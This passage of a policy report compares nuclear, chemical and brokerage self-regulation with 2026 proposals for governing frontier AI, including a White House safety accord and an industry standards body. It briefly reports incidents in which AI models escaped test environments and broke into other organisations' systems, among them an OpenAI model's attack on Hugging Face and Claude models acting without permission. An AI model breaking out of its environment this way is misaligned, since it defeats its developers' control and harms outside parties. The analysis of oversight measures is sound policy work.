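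INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each team had about 20 members. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from power companies for 18 months or more, and the rest came from other companies for that inspection only. The team spent two weeks at the site and several more weeks on preparation and review. INPO paid salaries comparable to the industry's, which government agencies often cannot do. Its budget in 2010 was $99 million, or nearly $1 million per reactor.

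Every year INPO's president gathered the chief executives of the 26 companies in a private room and told them how each site had scored, from 1 (best) to 5. An executive whose plant scored 4 had to explain why on the spot. A score of 5 meant a shutdown, though no plant had scored 5 since the late 1980s. One chief executive said this focused the industry's entire leadership on whichever company was doing badly.

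The scores also affected what power companies paid for insurance, because the mutual insurer that covered their plants looked at INPO's scores and charged safer plants less. A company that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere. No company had ever tried, and the insurer would probably have considered withdrawing its cover.

INPO showed its power at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania where its inspectors had reported serious problems since December 1984, including staff asleep at work. The operator's response did not satisfy INPO, whose concerns prompted the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to shut the plant down. INPO then convened an industry panel, which condemned the operator's plan for reopening, and several senior executives lost their jobs in 1988. The penalty was severe, but it came more than three years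 after the first warnings, and INPO needed a government agency to close the plant.

### Why companies listened to INPO

The best-known account of INPO is by Joseph Rees, who argues in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that self-regulation transformed nuclear safety. The title refers to the risk that an accident at any nuclear plant could ruin every company that owned one. Before Three Mile Island, in Rees's account, each company behaved like "an island unto itself". Afterwards, executives came to see the worst-run plant as a threat to them all. INPO built on this by teaching a shared idea of what a responsible plant manager does, so that a poor score was a professional disgrace as well as an expense.

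King and Lenox draw on Rees to give three reasons why INPO apparently succeeded where Responsible Care did not. INPO involved only a few companies. Government regulation of electricity limited competition between them, so a company lost little by helping another improve. The NRC also backed the scheme, and Rees called it a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

Some critics doubt that the NRC was a tough regulator. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?* (1999), a report by the watchdog group POGO, takes its title from an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had given in to industry pressure and "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has also accused INPO of inspecting some plants too leniently and asked whether a body funded by the industry can be impartial. INPO keeps its scores secret, so outsiders cannot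 check them against what happened at the plants.

Nuclear plant safety improved after INPO was founded. Automatic emergency shutdowns became much rarer, and by 2011 a measure of radiation accidents had fallen to a sixth of its 1980s level. But every company joined INPO at about the same time, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained decades of experience with much the same reactors. Nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to INPO, but it probably deserves a good deal of the credit because its inspectors followed up closely on problems.

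### Stockbrokers who stay in business

FINRA, which every American brokerage firm has to join, has formal powers that INPO lacks, including the power to bar a broker permanently. It took its present form in 2007, when the brokers' own regulator, founded in 1939, merged with the enforcement arm of the New York Stock Exchange. Customers can look up a broker's disciplinary record in BrokerCheck, FINRA's free public database.

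Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used that database for *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), which covers every American financial adviser registered between 2005 and 2015. They found that 7% had a record of misconduct, and that the figure was over 15% at some of the largest firms. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

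About half of advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those found another in the industry within a year, which implies that roughly seven in ten were still working in finance a year later. Their new employers tended to have more offenders on staff already. Misconduct was more common in places with many elderly or less educated residents, who may be less likely to check a database.

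FINRA could identify repeat offenders from its own records and had the authority to bar the worst of them, yet many continued to advise the public. This is a serious problem for the view that the power to punish is enough. An organisation funded by its members may be reluctant to use its harshest penalties often. Some offences are minor, though, and a lifetime ban for each would be unjust. These results also don't show that FINRA fails overall, because nobody knows how much misconduct there would be without it.

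Courts can limit those penalties too. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not expel the firm Alpine Securities before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had a chance to review the decision. The court thought it was probably unconstitutional for a private body to put a company out of business without government review.

The SEC's own voluntary scheme fared worse. From 2004, it let the largest investment banks assess their own risks. According to the National Commission, the SEC's chairman ended the scheme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had badly underestimated the danger of falling house prices.

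### What carries over to AI and robots

The three schemes differ in several ways that could explain their results:

| | Responsible Care before 2002 | INPO | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a company stay out? | Yes | In theory, but it might lose its insurance | No |
| Who checks? | The company itself | INPO staff and engineers from other companies | FINRA staff |
| What happens to a poor performer? | Pressure from other members | Higher premiums, and possibly a shutdown by the regulator | A fine, suspension or ban |
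| What can the public see? | Emissions, under a separate law | Very little | Disciplinary records |

Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has few companies, and their engineers could understand one another's systems well enough to inspect them. Robot makers are more like chemical manufacturers. They are numerous and vary widely in quality, and many are unknown to customers, so a careless company could more easily use an industry label to look responsible.

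Competition is the biggest difference between AI and nuclear power. An electricity company could teach another how to run a reactor safely without losing customers, but an AI developer that slows down for safety, or explains its methods to a competitor, may lose its lead. AI developers also don't yet act as if an accident at one company would hurt them all. Anthropic responded to OpenAI's August pause by pointing to its own safeguards. After Three Mile Island, a nuclear company had less to gain from such a reply because the public blamed the whole industry.

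AI also changes much faster than reactors do. A developer may release several models between two INPO-style inspections, so inspectors would need to be present almost continuously. The National Commission foresaw a similar difficulty in offshore oil, where companies use more varied technology than nuclear plants do and worry about revealing secrets to competitors. The oil industry set up a safety centre after the 2010 spill, but placed it inside its main lobbying group. The National Academies warned that this raised doubts about the centre's objectivity. An AI safety body could avoid that problem by leaving lobbying to a separate organisation.

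Self-regulation of driverless cars already has the threat of state action behind it, because California can take away a company's permits, as it did with Cruise. Frontier AI developers in the United States face a weaker threat, because California's SB 53 provides for fines but gives the state no power to withdraw a model. A body modelled on FINRA, such as the one now planned for AI, would need a law to make membership compulsory. Without such a law, its members might also break antitrust law by punishing a competitor, which is one reason the chemical association relied on gentle pressure.

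Insurance would be easier to copy for robots than for frontier models. An insurer can use injury records and tests to estimate what a warehouse robot's accidents will cost, and can charge more for a machine that fails the tests. It has no comparable records for a catastrophe caused by an AI model. Nuclear insurers had few disasters to learn from either, but they could use INPO's scores, and federal law limited how much an accident could cost the companies.

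Public data may be the easiest condition to reproduce. King and Lenox could show the weakness of Responsible Care only because a law made every large plant report its emissions, whether or not its owner had joined. They noted that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. Crash reports provide similar data for driverless cars. Frontier AI has no equivalent data for comparing the safety of a scheme's members with that of other developers, because California keeps its AI incident reports confidential and companies choose most of the tests they publish.

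## The 2026 White House accord and the plan for an industry standards body

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page safety promise at the White House. The companies endorsed "four layers of controls and audits" for frontier models. By then, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also planning a permanent standards body modelled on FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme gives two reasons for caution about both schemes, since it started without outside inspectors and had no real penalties.

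The document's full name is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name comes from an executive order Trump signed the same day, which replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

The meeting followed a summer of accidents, the best known being OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) adds that Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta had also disclosed an incident. Half the signatories had therefore recently lost control of a model during testing, which explains why the accord covers training as well as release.

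### Four layers of checks

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a wire story that quotes much of the accord's text, describes the four layers. The first includes monitoring a model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend.

| Layer | What each company should have | What the accord leaves open |
|---|---|---|
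| Controls | Monitoring of a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and measures to stop it breaking into other systems | How dangerous a model must be before the company holds it back |
| Internal check | A team with the power to confirm that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults | Whether the team can delay a release |
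| Outside check | An independent auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work | Who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see and who reads the findings |
| Board oversight | An independent committee of directors that receives reports from everyone above | What the committee must do if managers ignore it |

This is a sensible structure, and large companies use something similar to check their accounts, but its value depends on the third column. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) identifies four choices that determine how much an internal audit can find out: whether to examine only the company's models or also the systems and management around them, whether to use its own staff or outsiders, how often to audit, and how much secret information to show the auditors. The accord settles very little of this. A company could meet the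 second layer with a yearly audit of its released models, which would miss the models that only its staff use and most of what happens in training.

The second layer deals with a real problem. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings about security months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, OpenAI had people who could see the danger but no one who could make executives act on it. Signatories of the 2023 White House commitments had also promised to empower their safety teams, but few published evidence that they had.

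The effect of the board committee would vary by company. It would change little at OpenAI, which already has a board committee that oversees its safety decisions. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so he could replace directors who tried to stop a release. Nvidia mainly sells chips to AI developers, and it is unclear which of its products the accord covers.

### "Should" and "will"

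In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin finds that the accord fails the legal test for agreements between companies and the US government committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks. Those agreements must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. Martin used to help run the committee, where his job was to negotiate agreements that companies could not evade.

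Martin objects mainly to the words "believe" and "should" in the companies' statement that they "believe" each company "should" implement the four layers. He argues that a government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody can show that a company has broken a statement of belief. The word "will" comes only at the end, where the companies promise that they "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices".

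That reading is slightly too harsh. The accord's closing passage describes the controls and audits as critical and adds that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not a law requires it. As a whole, the document commits each signatory to all four layers. A company that had no outside auditor a year from now would plainly have broken its word, and outsiders could probably find that out by asking for the auditor's name. It would be much harder to show that a company's auditor was not a good one.

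The accord's most firmly worded promise is to hold meetings, which the companies wanted to do anyway. In September, Amodei's essay on "pacing the frontier" asked the government, among other things, to waive antitrust restrictions so that AI developers could work together on safety. Under American antitrust law, agreements between competitors to hold back their products are suspect, even when made for a good reason. Martin thinks the president's signature could plausibly be read as a signal that federal enforcers wouldn't challenge such cooperation. If so, the accord may do more by permitting the companies to cooperate than by asking anything of them individually. But a signal isn't a legal exemption, since state attorneys general and private parties can also sue under antitrust law, and a later administration might see the matter differently.

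### The auditor, the cost and the penalty

The third layer offers the best chance of catching a breach, and the choice of auditor could decide whether it does. Suppose an auditor has a 70% chance of spotting a serious fault in a company's controls (the figure is invented). A company with such a fault that hires one auditor has a 30% chance of a clean report. If it can quietly consult three and rely on whichever is most favourable, the chance that at least one of them misses the fault is

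1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

or about 66%. Real auditors would make some of the same mistakes, so the true figure would be lower, but the company would still gain by shopping around. A rule that it must disclose every audit it commissions would remove that advantage. So would letting somebody else assign the auditor.

The four layers are cheap for these companies to set up, but acting on what they reveal could be very expensive. Martin's second objection is that the accord leaves the commercial incentives unchanged. He argues that a company will move money from capabilities to safety only when the next dollar earns as much there. Suppose another $10 million spent on a model's abilities would bring in $30 million, while the same amount spent on safety would cut the chance of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point, which is worth $10 million. A company that cares only about profit will spend the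 money on abilities. If the accident would cost the company $3 billion instead, the two uses would be worth the same. This pressure is strongest for companies that are losing money. According to Reuters figures that Martin cites, Anthropic made an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025, although its revenue had grown by more than 1,000% to $4.6 billion.

The accord provides no penalty for breaking it. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump said that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with people who misused AI, but he did not mention the Federal Trade Commission. The commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, and it has treated broken privacy promises as deception. It could in principle treat a broken promise about audits the same way.

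Private lawsuits are a more immediate threat. OpenAI already faces a class action over the attack on Hugging Face, and Duball notes that the plaintiffs reject the idea that a model's autonomy excuses the company that built it. The accord could help such plaintiffs. A published safety standard can show that a robot maker knew of a hazard, and a company that has called outside audits "critical" would struggle to explain in court why it had none. Investors may also have a claim. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and American securities law forbids companies to mislead shareholders about anything important. If Anthropic falsely said it had independent audits, that might cost it more than breaking the accord would.

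### Who likes the accord

Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and treated the matter as more or less finished. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, contrasts this with Amodei, who told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Zuckerberg used the same phrase, but he and Amodei want very different things to come next, so a short, vague text was probably the only kind both would sign.

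In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" that charts a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but adds that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. There are good reasons for this view. Six competitors have accepted the same duties, so none can object that checking its controls would put it at a disadvantage. The duties include an outside check, which California and New York both dropped from their laws. The companies can also revise the duties as soon as they learn something new, whereas Congress seems unable to pass anything. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the principles of an earlier congressional task force.

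Some people who want outside checks on AI companies also distrust a federal agency. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that AI companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standards and audits rather than a regulator that the White House controls. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic somewhat supports this argument. The government labelled the company a security risk, unlawfully in one judge's view, because the company had criticised it in public. It might also use a power over model releases to punish critics. This is a reason to make a regulator independent of the president, but it doesn't show that companies will behave well without a regulator.

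The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord can work only if binding enforcement or federal oversight backs it. The history of nuclear power supports this view, because even INPO, the industry's self-regulatory body, needed a government agency to close the Peach Bottom plant.

There have been a few signs of progress since September. OpenAI's pilot with METR and other outside groups, which the company described in November, closely fits the third layer. But OpenAI had already been tightening its rules since the summer, so the accord may have had little to do with the pilot. In October Britain's AI Security Institute published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), offering to help developers work out better controls, particularly for risks that arise while a model is still in development. The institute hopes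 the results could later inform formal technical standards, but it does not want to impose requirements. Such work could eventually give auditors something definite to test. The accord sets no deadline for companies to put the four layers in place.

### A FINRA without the government

OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to the Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). More details had emerged ten days later, mostly from unnamed people who spoke to the news site The Information, and Stan (2026) summarises them in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The founders tentatively call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify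 outside auditors.

The third job would fill one of the largest gaps in the accord, which calls for an auditor but doesn't define who is qualified to be one. If the authority also assigned auditors, a company could no longer choose a lenient one. The second job could be just as useful. An AI developer currently learns about a competitor's accident from the news, if at all, and could make the same mistake a month later. INPO's inspectors spread that kind of knowledge between nuclear plants.

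Under the current plan, the standards body would lack FINRA's compulsory membership and federal supervision. The three companies first wanted federal oversight, but that version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The founders have not said what the body could do to a member that broke its rules. Until they do, it looks more like the chemical industry's Responsible Care program than like FINRA.

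Responsible Care tended to attract companies that polluted more, but two of the authority's founders, Anthropic and OpenAI, have had some of the best safety grades among AI developers. The greater danger is that careless developers will stay out. Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the accord, but none is a founder of the authority. If the authority recommended three more weeks of tests before each release, a developer outside it could use those weeks to win customers.

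A voluntary body can sometimes make membership hard to refuse. Nuclear companies stayed in INPO partly because their insurer relied on its scores. Banks and hospitals could buy only from AI developers with a certificate from the authority, or a government could require the certificate in its contracts. Withdrawing the certificate would then be a real penalty. But this would also give the three founders some power over which competitors could sell to those customers, which is the sort of arrangement antitrust law exists to prevent. A board with a majority of outsiders would help, as would standards that anyone could read and challenge.

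The plan appeared while many people were calling for tougher measures. On 22 September, 21 countries and the European Union asked for international oversight of frontier AI. Bill Gates said the same month that self-regulation was not enough, and Nick Clegg, Meta's former head of global affairs, criticised it too. The founders hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. In late September they were still discussing well-known candidates to run it.

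### What companies ask of governments

The accord makes the companies look more united than they are. The big developers disagree about the most important question in regulating frontier models, which is whether anyone outside a company should be able to stop it releasing one. Huang nonetheless told reporters that developers were "moving together as one".

| Company | What it asks for | Who could stop a release |
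|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Slower development at the frontier, and a government power to block dangerous models | The government, with a court's approval |
| Microsoft | Licences for the most capable models | The agency that grants the licences |
| Google | An industry-funded body under government supervision | That body, if it had the power |
| OpenAI | National and international standards, with thresholds that developers agree on | Not yet clear |
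| Meta | No government review before release | Meta |

Anthropic has gone furthest in publicly supporting "pacing". As Martin explains it, Amodei's side of the debate uses the term to mean that a company shifts money, staff and computing power from making its best models more capable to making them easier to control and understand. A company could do some of that while still releasing products. But if pacing worked as intended, the company's models would improve more slowly, and a company that did it alone would fall behind. That is why Anthropic wants governments involved, and why it withdrew its unconditional promise to pause.

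OpenAI has moved towards this position. Sam Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that OpenAI would slow down, and called for national and international standards. The company has also asked Washington to lead a global effort on standards for AI systems that improve themselves, but it has not settled who should enforce them, which is the hardest part. OpenAI opposed California's first bill but now supports several state laws.

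Google has proposed an industry-funded regulator supervised by the government, which resembles how FINRA works. The body it is now helping to found lacks that supervision, so it is weaker than the one Google argued for. Google may reasonably think that an industry body could gain government supervision later. But FINRA's predecessor was set up under a federal law, so FINRA is not a precedent for adding the government afterwards.

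Microsoft, which did not sign the September accord, proposed in its 2023 paper *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* that developers of highly capable models should need a licence. A company would have to satisfy a regulator before selling its product, as an airline does before it flies, whereas companies usually answer for damage after the sale. Of the requests in the table, this would constrain developers most and also do the most to protect established companies, which have the money to pay lawyers and wait for approval.

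Meta disagrees with all of this. Zuckerberg has warned that a delay of even a month could endanger American leadership. Accepting that would rule out almost any useful review, because a government could hardly test a new model properly in less time. The objection has some merit when the government is slow or incompetent, and a reviewer who has to rely on the developer's own tests would cause delay without adding much safety. But OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026 suggest that a short delay need not do much damage.

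Smaller competitors complain that rules designed around the largest developers would shut them out. They are partly right. If audits and paperwork cost $5 million a year, that would be about 0.1% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue but 10% of revenue for a company that brought in $50 million. California avoided most of this problem by putting its main duties on developers with revenue above $500 million, for which the same expense would be at most 1%. An exemption by size is harder to defend if a small company trains a very capable model, and cheaper computing makes that more likely every year. It would be fairer to base the rules on what a model can do, but measuring that also costs money.

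Some of the apparent disagreement is about timing or vocabulary. All the signatories accept in principle that developers should test for severe risks and let an outsider examine their controls. Their substantive disagreements are over government authority and the speed of development. Anthropic and Microsoft have both proposed that a government be able to block a model before its public release, while Meta rejects that. Amodei and Altman both say that development should slow, while Zuckerberg thinks slowing is itself the danger. Better wording can't reconcile those positions, so an agreement that everyone could sign had to avoid them.

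### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which showed how the company would write such a power. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

They objected partly to how hard it would be to block a model. The government would have to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which is a demanding standard. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon might be extremely dangerous even if no attack were close, and most of the evidence would be inside the company. California's Department of Motor Vehicles did not have to persuade a judge before it took Waymo's cars off the freeways or suspended Cruise. OpenAI's proposal for safety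 cases would instead have the developer show that continuing is safe.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gives it an unusually good reason to oppose letting officials ban its products without a judge's approval. One compromise would be to let an agency suspend a release for a few weeks, then require it to convince a court to block the release for longer. This would let the agency act in time while limiting the damage a vindictive official could do.

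Critics also complained that evaluators would not need a licence. This is a serious omission because a company's choice of evaluator can determine what an audit finds, although the planned Standards Authority might make up for it by certifying auditors. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic had endorsed California's SB 53, and critics feared that a federal law could replace it with something weaker. The company conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

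Despite these faults, the bill would give an order to hold back a model the force of a court order, which neither the accord nor the authority can do. Safety advocates are right to compare it with the stronger bill, but Congress has passed neither, and the accord is still the rule in force at the federal level. The leak also shows the trouble with judging companies by their general statements. Anthropic says it wants governments to be able to block dangerous models, and the bill is consistent with that, but someone who read only the statement would have imagined a much broader power.

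### The King's ten principles

The most recent promises are also the least demanding. In September King Charles invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland to ask whether they could agree on a set of principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts discussions of public affairs, then helped to run confidential talks. The principles were launched at a Buckingham Palace reception on 4 December. The foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) names Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI among the contributors.

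The ten principles from King Charles's AI summit describe AI as an essential engine of human progress and call for prudence at the frontier, human accountability, a fair division of benefits and burdens, and care for the environment (Constantin, *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, 2026). People should remain responsible for the decisions with the greatest consequences, according to the Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). The EPSRC's principles made a similar point in 2010, insisting that humans, not robots, are responsible agents.

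The foundation acknowledges that the principles do not "prescribe a regulatory system". They are meant to help people ask the right questions when AI presents a new dilemma, so it would be unfair to fault them for lacking inspectors or fines. They could still have some influence. An employee objecting to a project can quote a document that the company helped to write, and objections from Google's staff have occasionally succeeded. The principle about grave decisions is the most likely to be useful this way, because companies are already selling models to armed forces.

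It would still be very hard to catch anyone breaking these principles, and a company could keep them without giving anything up. Amodei and Zuckerberg, for example, could each claim to be showing "prudence at the frontier". George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with governments, said at the launch that AI developers are responsible for ensuring that "safety sets the pace of progress". OpenAI did hold back a model that autumn, so the remark had some substance, but the principles do not require the company to do so again.

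Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles and said it was now up to engineers to put them into practice. An auditor could check each of the things he says this involves: making clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, from design to retirement; testing and monitoring the system as it changes; and being equipped to intervene when it goes wrong.
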